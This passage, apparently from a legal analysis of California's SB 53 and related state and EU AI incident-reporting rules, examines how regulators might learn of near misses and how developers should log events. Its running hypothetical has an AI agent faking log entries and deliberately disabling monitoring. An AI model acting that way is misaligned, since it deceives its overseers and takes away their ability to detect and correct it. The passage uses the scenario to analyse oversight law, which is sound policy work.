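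Fines of $1 million are unlikely to worry a company with billions in revenue. A public lawsuit may be a more effective threat, but an attorney general can sue over an unreported incident only after finding out about it. EU regulators likewise can't impose their larger fines for an unreported incident until they learn of it.

### Would planning documents reveal a near miss?

SB 53's planning and reporting duties overlap in two places. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The state could in principle learn from either document about events that don't meet the threshold for incident reporting.

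A developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. So if a developer writes in its framework that it will tell the Office of Emergency Services about every theft of model weights, failing to do so would violate SB 53, even though the law itself doesn't require such reports.

Promises of this kind have already led to a dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so.

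However, the law leaves the content of these promises to the company. SB 53 mentions only critical safety incidents in this part of the framework, so a developer can limit its procedures to the four categories of such incidents. A company can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, so a careful lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible.

The summaries of internal-use assessments are more promising, because developers send them to the state whether or not anything has gone wrong, normally every three months. Developers file them through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The assessments should also cover the relevant risk, because the framework has to address "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

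Of the six events, only the faked log entries clearly belong in such a summary. The nerve-agent plot involved a customer's use of the model. The theft involved stored weights, and the law treats storage and use as different activities. The technician's injury and the attack on the shipping company would belong only if the developer had been using the model internally at the time.

The summary might not mention even the faked log entries, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't say what it must contain. Suppose the agent fakes the entries on 10 February 2027 and the next summary is due on 31 March. The company could write only that it has reassessed the risk of agents evading oversight and still considers it low. The Office would have no reason to suspect that anything had happened.

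The best legal argument for including the event is that SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether public or not. If the company described its monitoring as reliable in a summary seven weeks after an agent had defeated it, that could well be misleading. Leaving monitoring out of the summary would be harder to challenge, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

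Timing is another weakness. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the Office in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

California's Office must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets the Office share incident reports with other parts of government, but it doesn't mention sharing summaries. The anonymised annual report covers only critical safety incidents. People outside a small part of one agency might therefore never learn of a near miss described in a summary. New York's new office, by contrast, may share both summaries and incident reports with other government bodies.

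Outsiders could also infer a near miss from what a large developer publishes. If the developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. If the new framework suddenly promised tamper-proof logs, outsiders might suspect that the old logs had been tampered with, but they would be guessing.

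The EU's Code isn't much faster. A serious incident report should include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses, but the initial report doesn't have to. If no serious incident follows a near miss, there is no incident report, and the AI Office would depend on the company's updates to its risk documents for the data.

The overlapping provisions therefore give California some chance of learning about a near miss during internal use, though several weeks late and in whatever detail the company chooses. They do almost nothing to reveal thefts of model weights or plots by customers. The Legislature could easily improve them by requiring each summary to list any event since the previous one that changed the company's assessment or showed that a safeguard had failed.

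### Relying on federal reporting rules

A developer may eventually be able to replace California's incident reports with federal ones. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Once a developer declares to the Office that it intends to use the designated federal standard, it can comply with SB 53's incident-reporting section by meeting that standard.

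Once a developer has made this choice, violating the federal standard also violates California law. This matters most for guidance, which is usually voluntary. A developer that opted into a federal guidance document would make it enforceable against itself until it withdrew its declaration or the Office revoked the designation.

California doesn't require developers who report under the federal rule to send those reports to the state as well, so the Office could stop receiving incident reports directly. New York has the same kind of provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

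One federal rule might not satisfy every state. The AI Incident Reporting Act proposed in Congress would give developers seven days to report an incident, which is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours. California might accept that deadline while New York might not. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) adds that the federal government may challenge the state laws, and that it is unclear whether the option to follow federal rules would reduce this risk.

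### A single log or separate procedures

To organise this work, a developer could keep one internal log of anything that might be reportable under any of the laws, then decide which authorities to tell. Or it could write a separate procedure for each law, with its own trigger and staff.

Separate procedures are attractive because each team applies only one definition. The California team, for example, would never see a complaint about the hiring tool. The developer would also create fewer internal records of alarming events that turned out not to be reportable, which would leave fewer records for a plaintiff's lawyer to demand.

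But a developer with separate procedures can miss a required report. If a security engineer checks the theft of the weights against California's definition and finds that nobody has been hurt, the engineer may close the case and miss the EU's five-day deadline. If the thieves use the model to injure someone six months later, California's duty to report then arises, and the company needs someone who remembers the theft. Separate teams may also describe the same event differently, and officials may notice the contradictions because California's Office can share its reports with the federal government.

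A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping a single log of every theft of weights, deception by a model, injury, credible complaint of discrimination and failed safeguard. If the log collected 300 entries a month and each first review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 75 hours a month, or about half of one employee's time. That is little staff time for a company of this size, though investigating the serious entries would take far longer.

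Lawyers who advise these companies tend to favour shared processes. Latham & Watkins recommends that companies subject to both of the EU's reporting regimes align their procedures where possible. The firm also expects programmes built for California and New York to meet Illinois's rules with modest adjustments. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* supports keeping a log because the early signs of a serious incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of it.

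A wide log can put the company at risk because it records what the company knew and when. An entry such as "agent disabled monitoring, probably deliberate" could start New York's 72-hour reporting period if it contains enough facts to support a reasonable belief. From 2028, an independent auditor will also check large developers' compliance with the Illinois law every year, with access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company should record each event and, if it decides not to report it, the reason, because a dated explanation is much easier to defend than no explanation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

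A company can log many events without reporting them all, and over-reporting carries legal risks. California's form requires the reasons an incident qualifies, so if the company reports the faked log entries as a precaution, it has to explain why they might show materially increased catastrophic risk. A court might later treat that explanation as an admission. The report would also seem inconsistent with a quarterly summary in which the company called the same risk low. The Code states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but SB 53 contains no such assurance.

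An unnecessary report is also less certain to stay confidential. SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from California's public records law. If the event wasn't a critical safety incident, a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Other exemptions might still protect trade secrets and security details, but a company volunteering information about a near miss should get legal advice before it files.

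Under-reporting is riskier overall. Besides risking fines, a company that hides an event may later make misleading statements about its risks, which is a separate violation. Its employees may also report the event. SB 53 protects staff who tell the Attorney General about violations, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Directors who learned of an unreported incident this way would struggle to claim later that they didn't know about it.

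Most large developers would do better to keep one log that covers a broad range of events, then use the same facts to decide separately whether to report to each authority. They should make the first decisions within a day, because New York and Illinois allow only three days to report. In borderline cases, the company can report to California, say that it isn't sure the event qualifies, and amend the report once it knows more.
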